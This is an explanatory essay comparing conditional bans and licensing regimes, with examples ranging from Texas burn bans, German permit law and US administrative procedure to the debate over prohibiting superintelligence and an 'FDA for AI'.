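# Conditional bans and licensing as ways to control dangerous capabilities

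## What a conditional ban and a license each require

A conditional ban is a rule that forbids an activity until a stated condition holds. A license is permission, given to a named applicant, to do something the law otherwise forbids. Governments use both to control things that could cause harm, including medicines, pesticides, driving, outdoor fires and research on viruses. Both forbid something at first but can allow it later, and people who write and study such rules disagree about how much the two differ in practice.

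In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). During 2026, US officials, companies and legislators argued over whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, should need government approval before release.

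### The vocabulary

A Texas burn ban is a conditional prohibition. Under state law, a county may forbid outdoor fires once the Texas Forest Service uses a dryness index to determine that there is a drought (Public.Law, *Tex. Local Gov't Code Section 352.081*). The order expires when the Forest Service determines that the drought is over. That determination is the ban's lifting condition, meaning what must be true, or what somebody must do, before a prohibition ends. Fort Bend County, near Houston, adopted such an order on August 27, 2026, with a fine of up to $500 for violations (Fort Bend County, 2026).

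In Britain, *Part III Licensing of drivers of vehicles* (2012), a part of the Road Traffic Act, makes it an offence to drive a motor vehicle on a road except in accordance with a driver's license. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute on how US federal agencies make rules and decisions, defines "license" far more broadly, to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and any "other form of permission". In *The Permit Power Revisited*, the law professors Biber and Ruhl (2016) prefer the word "permit" and define it more narrowly: a statute must authorize the permission, an administrative agency must grant it at its discretion, courts must be able to review the decision, and the law must otherwise prohibit the act. They place permits on a spectrum between exemptions, where nobody needs permission, and prohibitions, where nobody can get it.

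Pre-market approval is a license that an authority gives a particular product after reviewing evidence and before the product goes on sale. Wi-Fi routers need one in the United States. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Approval Guide*, a device that emits radio waves needs authorization under the agency's rules before anyone markets or imports it. In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, marketing includes advertising a device for sale.

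A moratorium is a temporary halt, by law or by agreement, with or without a stated condition for ending. Dane County (2026), in Wisconsin, voted in June 2026 to stop issuing zoning permits for very large data centers for 18 months while officials study them and write rules. WisPolitics reported that the county executive then signed the measure. That moratorium has only a time limit, while the Texas burn ban also has a condition for ending. Each burn ban order can last at most 90 days, and the county must adopt another to keep the ban in place longer.

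The last option is a funding pause, in which a government withholds public money until a condition is met. It does not bind anyone who can work without that money. In 2014, the U.S. Government paused new funding for certain gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, until it adopted a new policy (U.S. Government, 2014). It could only encourage privately funded laboratories to stop as well.

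### Defaults and the burden of proof

Biber and Ruhl sort permits by their default, meaning whether the law allows or forbids an activity before anyone has made a decision about it. Under a "specific permit", the activity is prohibited until the agency permits it. The applicant submits an extensive file, the agency examines it, the two may negotiate terms, and the applicant waits for an order. Under a "general permit", the activity is allowed by default. The agency assesses a whole category of activity in advance, and anyone who fits the category may go ahead, sometimes without notifying the agency, unless the agency withdraws its approval.

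Whoever bears the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and loses if nobody does. In its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the European Commission explained how requiring prior approval shifts this burden. European law treats medicines, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until proven otherwise, so the companies that want to sell them must do the scientific work. Where prior approval isn't required, a user, a consumer association or a public authority may have to show that a product is dangerous. If studies are few and inconclusive, a company can't sell a new pesticide, but a new floor polish stays on sale even if a consumer complains about it.

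When an activity is banned by default, the person who wants to do it doesn't always have to prove that it should be allowed. During a Texas burn ban, for example, a rancher who wants to burn brush doesn't have to show that the drought has ended. The Forest Service monitors the drought index and must by law notify the county when the drought ends.

### One condition for everybody, or one for each applicant

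A class-level condition, once met, lifts the restriction for everyone at once, while an applicant-level condition must be met separately by each applicant or product. *Land Use Moratoria* (2010), a New York Department of State guide for local officials, describes two New York towns that illustrate the difference.

In 1989 Clifton Park limited how many building permits a housing project could get each year in one congested part of town. The limit was to last until a particular highway interchange was complete, or for five years at most. This was a class-level condition because completing the interchange would lift the limit for every builder in the area at once, and no builder could get it lifted sooner by building better houses.

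Ramapo, New York, required a developer to have 15 points before it would approve a subdivision. It awarded points for the sewers, drainage, parks or schools, roads and firehouses available to the site, and a developer could earn points by paying for missing facilities. A developer who didn't pay for any might wait up to 18 years. The New York Department of State does not count Ramapo's law as a moratorium, because it allowed development under certain conditions.

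Many rules combine features of a conditional ban and a license. The Texas burn ban ends for everybody at once, but while it lasts, certified and insured burn managers may still set controlled fires if they meet the state's standards. Under European law on novel foods, those that Europeans have not traditionally eaten, one company applies and provides the evidence, but any food business may then sell the approved food. An EU document quoted by Just Food said this saves other companies from having to submit the same application again. But Patrick Coppens of the trade association Food Supplements Europe warned in Food Manufacture's *EU novel foods overhaul gets a cautious welcome* (2018) that some companies would not invest in safety studies if they could not be certain of a return.

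Whether one finding can cover everyone depends on how similar the cases are. Biber and Ruhl recommend general permits when the risk is low and instances of the activity are similar, and specific permits when the risk is high and the instances vary. They consider mixed cases harder, such as an activity that is very dangerous but nearly identical wherever it happens, and suggest something between the two for those.

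### Six questions to ask of any such rule

The labels overlap, so it helps to put the same questions to every rule, whatever its drafters named it.

1. Who may ask for permission? Dane County will not even receive applications for large data centers during its 18 months. The US National Institutes of Health, in NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), took the other course and went on accepting applications for the paused research, though it would not fund them.

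2. Who decides? Several bodies may share the job. In Fort Bend County the commissioners impose the burn ban and the Forest Service determines whether there is a drought, but the county judge may also rescind the order after consulting the fire marshal. The answer affects which procedures apply. The Administrative Procedure Act, for instance, defines "agency" in a way that leaves out Congress.

3. By what standard? Two officials who consult the same drought index should read off the same number. The gain-of-function pause allowed an exception for research that the head of a funding agency found "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", and two sensible people could disagree about that for a long time.

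4. By when? An authority may have a duty to decide, which is a legal obligation to answer an application, usually within a set or reasonable time. Bans can have deadlines too, in the form of a date on which they lapse. New York judges expect one in a land-use moratorium, and a reasonable one: in 1985 an appeals court struck down the town of Stanford's after more than five years, even though the town had by then adopted a master plan and drafted a zoning ordinance.

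5. What holds if nobody decides? Silence can favor either side. If the commissioners of a Texas county do nothing for 90 days, their burn ban lapses and people may light fires again. If a licensing office loses a learner's application, the learner still may not drive. Sometimes the body that imposed the ban is also the one that must bring about its end, and New York's highest court has dealt with that situation. It held in *Charles v. Diamond* that a village which blocked construction until it had repaired its own sewers could be liable for damages if it delayed unreasonably.

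6. Can anyone withdraw the permission? The Administrative Procedure Act treats suspension and revocation as parts of licensing, alongside the original grant. General permits are harder to take back, since an agency that wants to revoke one completely may first have to give public notice and hear comments, as Biber and Ruhl point out. When a burn ban ends, no individual holds a permission that the county could cancel. It would have to adopt a new order against everybody.

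### One machine, two rules

A hypothetical machine called the flash boiler heats water for commercial laundries at very high pressure and has burst several times in trials. Engineers have agreed on a safety test in which three boilers of the same model must each run for 1,000 hours at one and a half times their working pressure without cracking.

A legislature could write a test into a ban: "No one may sell or operate a flash boiler. This prohibition ends when the legislature resolves that flash boilers have passed the thousand-hour test." Or it could write the same test into a licensing law: "No one may sell or operate a flash boiler unless the Boiler Office has licensed the model. The Office shall license any model that passes the thousand-hour test, shall answer each application within 180 days, and may revoke the license of a model that proves unsafe."

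| Question | Ban lifted by the legislature | License issued by the Boiler Office |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask? | Nobody has a formal right to apply; a maker can write to legislators, as any citizen can | Any maker, for its own model |
| Who decides? | The legislature, by vote | The Boiler Office |
| By what standard? | The thousand-hour test, for flash boilers as a class; no rule compels a "yes" vote after a pass | The thousand-hour test, model by model; a pass obliges the Office to grant the license |
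| By when? | No date | 180 days from the application |
| What holds if nobody decides? | All flash boilers stay illegal | That model stays illegal, and its maker can ask a court to order an answer |
| Can anyone withdraw permission? | Only by a new law | Yes, the Office can revoke the license of a single model |

Suppose a firm named Arden runs the test in March and passes, while its competitor Brill has tested nothing. Under the ban, Arden sends its results to the legislature, which may hold hearings, put the matter off to the next session or never take it up. If the legislature passes the resolution in November, both firms may start selling the next morning, so Brill gains as much as Arden from a test that only Arden paid for.

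Under the license, Arden files its results in March and should have an answer by September. Brill cannot sell anything until its own model passes. If the Office misses its deadline, Arden's boilers remain illegal, but Arden can challenge the delay. US federal law, for example, counts an agency's failure to act as agency action, so a court can review it.

Two years later a Brill boiler bursts in a laundry. If the legislature lifted the ban, it must now pass a new statute to stop Brill's sales, and a statute against flash boilers in general would stop Arden's too. If the Boiler Office instead licensed both models, it can revoke only Brill's license.

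Several of these answers come from choices the drafters could have made differently. They could have made the ban lapse after a year unless the legislature renewed it, much as the Texas burn bans lapse after 90 days, or left the 180 days out of the license.

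## The view that a conditional ban is a license under another name

In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from November 2025, the guests argued over whether to ban superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. Tegmark, who spoke for the ban, is an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. Ball, who spoke against the ban, is a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

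Ball objected that a law against superintelligence would have to define it, and that the definition would probably catch useful and harmless systems too. Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could set safety standards, and a company would have to show an "FDA for AI", modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, that its system met them. For example, the company might have to show that the system would not teach terrorists to make bioweapons, or that people could keep it under control. If the company couldn't make its case, the agency would reject the system until it could.

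Ball answered that this was no longer a ban but "a kind of licensing regime". Tegmark did not dispute this and said it was "very much inspired by how we do it for other tech." About 45 minutes later, Ball described the proposal again, as a system in which some group of people must say yes before anyone builds superintelligence, and Tegmark said, "Just like drugs." In closing, Ball said that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the actual statement.

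Ball had a point, because Tegmark described an approval agency when the discussion turned to how a law would work. Tegmark did once describe the ban itself, saying that nobody should be free to build superintelligence before people can control it. But Tegmark also said that the statement was vague on purpose, because a public call for a ban creates the political will and experts then work out the details. On that account, a government would meet the demand for a ban by passing a licensing law. Stuart Russell's remark that the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense fits this reading.

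However, the statement is about developing superintelligence, while most of Tegmark's earlier examples were about selling or releasing a product. One of the statement's two conditions is also public support, which had no part in the "FDA for AI", where independent experts would weigh the benefits against the harms.

### One condition, written two ways

A short proof in deontic logic shows that "forbidden unless C" and "allowed only if C" mean the same thing for any condition C. Deontic logic studies how ideas such as the obligatory, the permissible and the impermissible fit together, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* sets out the standard scheme. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright took permission as the one undefined idea and defined the others in terms of it. According to *The Logic of Morality*, he defined an act as forbidden if it is not permitted.

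Take the flash boiler again. "Selling flash boilers is forbidden unless C" means that if C is false, selling them is forbidden. By von Wright's definition, that is the same as saying that if C is false, selling them is not permitted. Now turn the sentence around: if selling them is permitted, C must be true. And that is what "selling flash boilers is allowed only if C" means. With P for "selling is permitted", the two sentences are

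not-C → not-P

and

P → C,

and logicians count these as equivalent, because both rule out the same single case, in which selling is permitted and C is false.

Neither sentence guarantees that anyone may sell a boiler once C is true, just as a rule that only adults may drive doesn't let every adult drive. To guarantee that, the drafters have to add "and if C is true, selling is permitted." The flash boiler licensing law had a similar provision, which obliged the Boiler Office to license any model that passed the test. The ban didn't, but its drafters could have added one.

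Legal theorists disagree about whether exceptions are separate from rules. If they are, a ban with a waiver might differ from a license because it is a prohibition plus an exception. Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, gives the example of a sign that reads "Do not enter unless authorized personnel", and treats the "unless" clause as part of the rule. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Finkelstein quotes, goes further and sees "no difference between adding an exception to a rule and simply changing it". If Schauer is right, a ban with a waiver is a single rule about who may do what, and the drafters could have written it as a licensing law.

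Finkelstein thinks this goes too far. A legislature can define murder to exclude killing in self-defense, or it can list self-defense separately as a defense. The same killings are crimes either way. But prosecutors must prove every element of an offense, while the law can require the accused to prove a defense, so Finkelstein argues that the choice affects how much the presumption of innocence protects the accused. Two rules can therefore allow and forbid the same acts but differ in who has to prove what.

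The word "permitted" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that nobody has forbidden an act or that somebody has authorized it. *Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive* points out that a child whom nobody has forbidden to smoke can't claim that somebody gave permission. Similarly, a Texas rancher may burn brush once the burn ban ends, but no official has given the rancher permission. A defender of the equivalence can reply that the fire is legal either way, and that a rancher deciding whether to burn needs to know only that.

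### Licenses nobody can get and bans anybody can escape

A more practical argument starts from Biber and Ruhl's observation that permits at the extremes "do not look much different from either exemptions or prohibitions". Suppose the legislature raised the flash boiler test from a thousand hours to a million. The Boiler Office would still accept applications, but it could not license any boiler for 114 years. Or suppose the legislature kept its ban but let the Office exempt any model that passed the thousand-hour test, and the Office exempted every one that did. Arden and Brill would then run the test, send in the results and wait, just as they would have under the license.

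Ball objected to a ban on superintelligence on the grounds that somebody has to build at least large parts of such a system to find out whether it is safe. The ban would therefore have to let a "specially sanctioned group" do the research, he argued, and that permission would in effect be a license.

An approval rule can come close to a ban. For example, backpackers in parts of Yosemite and two neighboring national parks in California must keep their food in a bear-resistant container from an approved list. *Ursack v. Sierra Interagency Black Bear Group* (Adelman, 2011), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how the company Ursack tried to get its lightweight bag, made of bulletproof fabric, onto that list.

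Bears ripped into the first model of the bag in the summer of 2001. Bears at a zoo punctured the second and got at the honey inside. The third kept the food in, but bears chewed the bag until the food was inedible and damaged the trees that held it. The fourth was approved for 2006, but the company couldn't get its usual fabric that year, and bears tore through the substitute. In 2007 the parks gave a fifth model a summer's trial that would end after three failures, and the testers counted at least six.

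For most summers after 2001, a hiker with an Ursack was no better off than if the parks had banned the bag by name. The retailer REI refused to stock it because Yosemite wouldn't approve it, according to the company. But Ursack redesigned the bag four times in those years, and it would have had much less reason to do so under a ban by name.

Other licenses have restrained very little. Under the US Animal Welfare Act, a zoo needs a license from the Department of Agriculture to exhibit animals. *Administrative License Renewal and Due Process* (Winders, 2018) describes a system in which a new applicant had to show that it met the welfare standards, but an existing licensee only had to send in a one-page form and pay an annual fee. The department called this "rubberstamping". On May 27, 2015, its inspectors found Cricket Hollow Zoo in Iowa violating 11 standards, affecting at least 77 animals,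 and the department renewed the zoo's license the same day.

If what matters is how hard the condition is to meet, it makes sense that Tegmark switched so freely between a ban and a license. He told Ball that he and three graduate students had calculated that a popular method for controlling superintelligence would fail 92% of the time in the most optimistic scenario. Anyone who believes that figure will expect an honest "FDA for AI" to reject every superintelligence a company could submit today, which for now would have the same effect as a ban.

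### What US law calls a license

American administrative law gives this view some support. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 has always defined "license" broadly enough to include a "statutory exemption". If a statute forbids something but lets an agency grant exemptions, an exemption looks like a license under the Act, whatever the statute calls it.

When the parks withdrew approval of Ursack's bag after the 2007 trial, the company relied on the broad definition. It argued that the bag's conditional approval for one summer had been a "license", and that the Park Service had revoked it without following the procedures the Act requires, but it lost its appeal.

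However, the definition covers only permission that an agency gives. Congress is not an agency under the Act, so if Congress itself voted to lift a ban on superintelligence, nobody would receive a license. The Act also classifies bans and licenses differently, listing "prohibition" as a kind of "sanction" and the grant of a license as a kind of "relief". Biber and Ruhl use "statutory exemption" only for an activity that the legislature itself has excused from needing permission. The statutory argument therefore applies to bans with exemptions that an agency grants, but not to a ban that only a legislature can end.

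### Opponents of regulation who see little difference

Critics of regulation also often treat conditional bans and licenses as the same thing, because they dislike licenses as much as bans. In the 1990s the law professor Richard Epstein attacked what he called the "permit power", in which a legislature prohibits an activity and then lets an agency authorize it on the agency's own terms. Epstein called this "a complete inversion of the proper distribution of power within a legal system", and a "racket". Biber and Ruhl agree that the power is vast and open to abuse, but call most of the rest of the critique an incomplete caricature of how permits work.

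In May 2026, the same worry arose over a proposal that would not have required anyone to get permission. President Trump was about to sign an executive order under which AI companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, called the president, and Trump postponed the signing. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Politico report that Sacks feared voluntary vetting would be a de facto licensing regime and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Lawfare gave a similar account of the call.

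Semafor reported that the order would not have created an official licensing regime, and a company that ignored it would not have broken any law. But Sacks was worried about how it would work in practice, and there was already some evidence for his concern. Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities, to the government and a select group of companies. When it wanted to add more companies, the White House reportedly blocked it. Kahn called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process", though it applied to just one model.

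Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that the order Trump signed in June ruled out any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The drafters evidently thought that no single term would cover everything they meant to exclude.

### What C can stand for

The logical proof works for any C, so it doesn't show what difference the choice of C makes. Three laws might each begin "Selling flash boilers is forbidden unless", state a different condition, and also allow the sale once that condition holds. As before, Arden's model passes the thousand-hour test in March, Brill has tested nothing, and the legislature doesn't vote until November.

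In the first law, the condition is that the model on sale has passed the test, so Arden may start selling in March and Brill may not. In the second, the condition is that engineers have shown that a flash boiler can pass. Both firms may start selling in March because this condition applies to the whole field. In the third, the condition is that the legislature has resolved that flash boilers are safe. Neither firm may sell until November, and if the legislature never votes, neither may ever sell, however many boilers pass.

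Many rules, like the Texas burn ban, depend on both a fact and an act of government. A learner driver has to pass a test, and an office also has to issue the license.

The Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions, broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in, but doesn't name anyone to declare them met. Under Tegmark's "FDA for AI", an agency would instead decide based on one company's evidence about one system. The two approaches could lead to different decisions. A company could have good evidence that its own system was safe years before the rest of the field agreed. Even after scientists agreed on how to build superintelligence safely, a careless company could still build an unsafe one.

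## The view that they differ in law and in effect

A conditional ban and a license can share a condition and still give people different rights. In the flash boiler example, Arden could ask a court to make the Boiler Office answer its license application, but under a conditional ban Arden could only write letters to the legislature. People who think the choice between the two matters often start with rights like these. They can also point to faulty tests, since a mistake about a whole class of products does different damage from a mistake about one product.

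### Two kinds of ban in German law

German lawyers distinguish two kinds of ban that an authority can waive. A "preventive ban with reserved permission" applies to activities that lawmakers consider acceptable. The state forbids them at first only so that an official can check each case, and an applicant who qualifies has a right to the permit. A "repressive ban with reserved exemption" applies to activities that lawmakers consider unwanted. The authority may make exceptions at its discretion, but even a well-qualified applicant has no right to one.

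The standard example of a preventive ban is the rule against building without a permit. In *Eine Säule der Gesellschaft*, a practice case for law students, Grigoleit and Klanten (2024) apply a building code under which the authority must grant the permit unless a rule of public law prevents it. An owner whose plans comply can therefore sue for the permit itself, not just for a reply.

Weapons of war are the usual example of a repressive ban. The German constitution lets people make, transport and market them only with the federal government's permission, and by statute nobody is entitled to that permission. *Verfassungsmäßigkeit eines Verbots von Rüstungsexporten* (2018), an opinion by the German parliament's research service, reports that most legal writers consider this ban repressive because the weapons are so dangerous. A minority consider it preventive. They hold that a company already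 has the right to trade in such weapons, and that the permit only lets it exercise that right after a check. The Federal Constitutional Court has left the question open.

The kind of ban a law contains depends on whether an applicant who meets the condition is entitled to permission. Neither the words "only with permission" nor the logical proof settles that question.

The difference also matters when a legislature wants to replace a permit system with a complete ban. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste examined whether parliament could forbid all arms exports without violating the constitutional freedom to practice an occupation. For weapons of war, they thought it probably could, partly because arms makers already have no right to a permit and must always expect a possible refusal. For other military goods, which include protective gear and software, they thought a complete ban would probably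 be unconstitutional. If bans and permit requirements were interchangeable, switching from one to the other would not need its own justification.

A permit requirement can be a burden even when everybody has a right to the permit. Since January 2026, a German law has required men over 17 to get permission from a military career center before they leave the country for more than three months. The center must grant it for any period in which the man is not due for call-up. Germany was not calling up anyone against their will, so arguably every man who asked was entitled to permission. *Verfassungsrechtliche Fragen zur Genehmigungspflicht für Auslandsaufenthalte nach § 3 Abs. 2 Wehrpflichtgesetz* (2026), from the same research service, suggests that a duty to notify the authorities would intrude less, because a man would not have to apply, wait for a decision or risk a refusal. By the time of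 that paper, the defense ministry had exempted everyone from the requirement.

Schreiber (2000), in *Das Regelungsmodell der Genehmigung im integrierten Umweltschutz*, discusses doubts about whether lawyers can tell the two German categories apart and whether they learn anything by doing so. Schreiber traces the categories to the jurists Otto Mayer and Richard Thoma, and also examines whether the constitution lets a legislature give environmental authorities discretion to refuse a permit. Such a permit would be hard to classify, because few people think that running a factory is undesirable in itself, yet the factory's owner would have no right to receive one.

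### The duty to decide

American federal law generally requires agencies to decide license applications, though it has no general rule that a qualified applicant must get a license. Under section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, in the National Archives text, an agency that receives an application for a license required by law must complete its proceedings and make its decision "within a reasonable time". Section 706(1) directs courts to compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay*.

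It is hard to decide what delay is reasonable. Many courts use six considerations from a 1984 case, *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*. An agency's timing should follow a "rule of reason", and a timetable set by Congress can show what is reasonable. Courts tolerate delay less when it threatens health and welfare than when it only costs money. They also consider whose interests the delay harms and what other work the agency would have to put off if it hurried. They can find a delay unreasonable without finding that the agency acted in bad faith. An applicant stuck in a long queue can easily lose under this approach, because moving one applicant to the front pushes the others back.

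Congress can be more demanding in particular fields. It has set targets for drug reviews, and since 2024 the U.S. Code's *Applicability of administrative procedure provisions; definitions* has required the nuclear regulator to provide "efficient and timely reviews" of license applications. That phrase doesn't specify a number of days, so a company trying to enforce it would still have to argue about what is timely.

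An agency that has a duty to decide may still refuse. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court explained that a court can order an agency to take a specific action the law requires, but cannot dictate the result where the law leaves the agency a choice. If the Boiler Office had discretion, Arden might win a lawsuit over the delay and then receive a refusal. Arden would still be better off than before, because it could challenge the refusal or redesign its boiler to meet the objections.

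There is no similar way to make Congress act, because it isn't an agency under the Act and no court can order it to vote to lift a ban. A court can strike down a ban that violates the Constitution, and changed facts occasionally help a challenger show that it does. In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), a Washington rent control case, the Supreme Court said that a law which depends on an emergency may cease to operate when the emergency ends. But Arden would have to show that the ban had become unconstitutional, which is much harder than showing that its boilers had passed a test.

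A ban that an agency imposes by rule falls in between. Anyone may petition a federal agency to repeal one of its rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) notes that an agency's duty to act within a reasonable time applies to rulemaking even if Congress has set no deadline. The petitioner can therefore demand an answer, though the agency has broad discretion to deny the petition.

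As with the flash boiler laws, drafters could change much of this. But unless Congress says otherwise, the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to decide applications for federal licenses. No such duty applies when drafters leave the lifting of a ban to Congress.

### General and specific permits

A permit can cover a whole class or a single applicant, which Biber and Ruhl call general and specific permits. On Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, a review of their article highlights their point that this difference usually matters more than the difference between a general permit and an exemption, or between a specific permit and a prohibition. If that's right, whether to call a rule a ban or a license may matter less than whether officials will examine products one at a time.

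The public and the courts mostly get involved with a general permit before anyone uses it, whereas they get involved with specific permits one application at a time.

The agency also learns from specific permits who is doing what and where, and it can combine the files to see how widespread a harm is. If a general permit requires no notice or reporting, the agency may not know who is using it. Specific permits, however, favor established firms, which have already gathered the data and learned the procedure, over small newcomers, for whom the fixed costs are a heavier burden.

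The paperwork and the agency's discretion can increase by small steps, which partly supports the last section's argument that licenses and bans differ only by degree. But Biber and Ruhl think other features change abruptly. For example, a court either can or can't review the decision on a particular project. If an agency keeps adding case-by-case checks to a general permit, a court may at some point treat each approval as a separate order, which is subject to different procedures.

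They also point out that an exemption is a safe harbor, so an agency can't bring an individual project that meets the exemption's terms back under regulation, even if the project is dangerous. A general permit does let the agency do this. When a legislature lifts a ban without replacing it, everyone in the field gets something close to an exemption.

A permit for a whole class of activities can allow some that nobody had in mind. The US Army Corps of Engineers issues general permits for work in wetlands and other waters. According to Legal Planet's *Of pipelines, protests and general permits* (2016), such a permit makes sense for a power line to a neighborhood when one pole has to stand in a wetland, but it is harder to justify for an oil pipeline hundreds of miles long. In *General Permits* (2016), Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette do not dispute Biber and Ruhl's theory but argue that agencies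 such as the Corps often abuse general permits in practice. Sapp and Lipscomb work for an environmental law group, so they may see more of the bad cases than the good ones.

### Ten systems and one test

The hypothetical numbers below illustrate the effect of testing a class or testing each product.

Suppose ten companies have each built an AI system, and all ten systems are unsafe. A regulator's test catches an unsafe system 98% of the time, so each has a 2% chance of wrongly passing. If the regulator tests every system separately and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.82. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

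1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18,

or about 18%. Now suppose that the regulator instead runs one test for the whole class, with the same error rate. The chance that any unsafe system gets out is only 2%.

The chance is also 2% with ten separate tests if their errors always coincide. This could happen if all ten companies built on the same underlying model and the test might not detect one of that model's flaws. The test would then either miss the flaw in all ten systems or catch it in all ten. Real errors would probably overlap only partly, which would put the chance between 2% and 18%.

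The comparison looks different if we count unsafe systems instead of asking whether there are any.

| How the regulator tests | Chance that at least one unsafe system passes | Average number of unsafe systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tests with independent errors | About 18% | 0.2 |
| One test for the whole class | 2% | 0.2 |
| Ten tests whose errors coincide | 2% | 0.2 |

The averages are equal because a class-wide error is rarer but releases all ten systems at once. With independent tests, the most common failure is that exactly one unsafe system gets through, which has about a 17% chance of happening. If a single unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the class-wide test is much better. If ten unsafe systems do ten times as much harm as one, neither method has an advantage.

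The chance of wrongly lifting the ban also stays at 2% only if the regulator runs the class-wide test once. If a legislature reconsidered its ban every year using a new test with independent errors, it would have an 18% chance of wrongly lifting the ban within ten years. A company that may resubmit the same unsafe system ten times has the same chance of getting it approved. A stricter test would reduce the risk in all these cases. To keep the total risk across ten independent tests at 2%, each test would need an error rate of about 0.2%.

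In the reverse case, nine of the ten products are safe and one is unsafe. A class ban keeps the unsafe product off the market, but also the nine safe ones. If the legislature then lifts the ban because the field as a whole looks safe, the unsafe product goes on sale without being checked. Separate tests do better. If the test wrongly fails 5% of safe products, an average of 8.55 of the nine safe ones pass, and the unsafe one still has only a 2% chance of passing.

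The choice between a conditional ban and licensing, like the choice between general and specific permits, depends on how similar the products are and how much harm a single product can do. A regulator may not know either of these when it has to choose.

### When waiting is worth the cost

A ban also gives people time, which can be valuable before a decision that nobody can undo. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who can develop land or preserve it. Development is irreversible, and the planner will know more about its costs and benefits later. They showed that the planner should be more reluctant to develop now than a simple comparison of expected benefits and costs would suggest, even if the planner doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry reached much the same result in *Investment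 Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) and called it the "irreversibility effect".

Suppose a town could stock its lake with a new kind of fish. If the fish is harmless, which is as likely as not, it will bring the town $1 million a year for the next ten years. Otherwise it will eat the native fish and cost the town $800,000 a year over those years. A study in tanks will show within a year whether the fish is harmless.

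If the fish can breed, nobody will be able to get them out again. Stocking the lake today is worth, on average and in millions of dollars,

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1.

If the town waits for the study, it loses a year of income but stocks the lake only if the fish is harmless. That is worth

0.5 × 9 = 4.5,

so waiting is far better, even though stocking the lake today would have paid off on average.

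If the fish are sterile and die within a year, the town can stock the lake today and simply stop if the study turns out badly. That is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.6,

slightly more than waiting. So it is the irreversibility that makes waiting so valuable here. The study matters just as much. If nobody carries it out, waiting a year and then stocking the lake with breeding fish is worth 0.9, which is less than stocking it today.

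This is a good argument for forbidding irreversible things until we know more, but it doesn't favor a class ban over a license, since a license also forbids sales until the authority has approved. The two can differ in how much anyone learns during the wait. Under the flash boiler ban, one firm's test could lift the ban for both firms, so each had a reason to leave the testing to the other. A government could address that by paying for the research itself.

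Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while a medicine that could have helped them is still under review.

### Who pays for the evidence

In *Research and the Approval Process*, Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani (2019) examined how approval rules affect how much research companies do. In their model, a company pays for research and profits from approval whether or not its product is good. An evaluator gains if it approves a good product and loses if it approves a bad one, but pays nothing for the research. Both sides see the results as they gradually come in, so they always agree on the probability that the product is good. The company gives up if that probability falls too low.

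If the evaluator had to decide on the spot, it would approve when the expected gain exceeded the expected loss. With q for the probability that the product is good, G for the gain from a good product and L for the loss from a bad one, that means

q × G > (1 − q) × L, or q > L / (G + L).

If a bad product does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the evaluator needs to be at least 80% sure that a product is good before approving it.

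Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements. Under "informer authority", the company makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request. It stops its research as soon as the probability reaches 80%, because more evidence would cost money and gain it nothing.

Under "no commitment", the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence. It spends nothing on that evidence, so it waits for a probability above 80% before approving. The company knows approval will be hard to get, so it gives up sooner when early results are disappointing.

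Under "evaluator commitment", the evaluator fixes its standard before the research begins. Its best choice is a lower standard than it would demand if it could keep asking for more, because the company will then persist for longer. Both sides are better off than without the commitment.

A legislature with a ban resembles the evaluator that can't commit. Legislators can ask for 2,000 hours even after Arden's boilers pass the thousand-hour test, so Arden may decide not to start. A licensing law that obliges the Boiler Office to approve any model that passes is a commitment. On this reasoning, a duty to approve could lead companies to do more safety research, and a ban with a vague condition could discourage the research that would show whether the condition is met.

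In the model, a strict evaluator isn't always best, and neither is a committed one. If research cost nothing and nobody minded waiting, a committed evaluator would make no mistakes, while companies with authority would get too many harmful products approved. But when research is expensive enough, giving the company authority is best for the company and the evaluator combined, because under the other arrangements the company gives up on research too early. Henry and Ottaviani also discuss McClellan (2017), who found that an evaluator free to adjust its standard should lower it when results are bad, to keep the company interested. That would be a strange way to run a safety test, even though the standard never falls below the break-even point.

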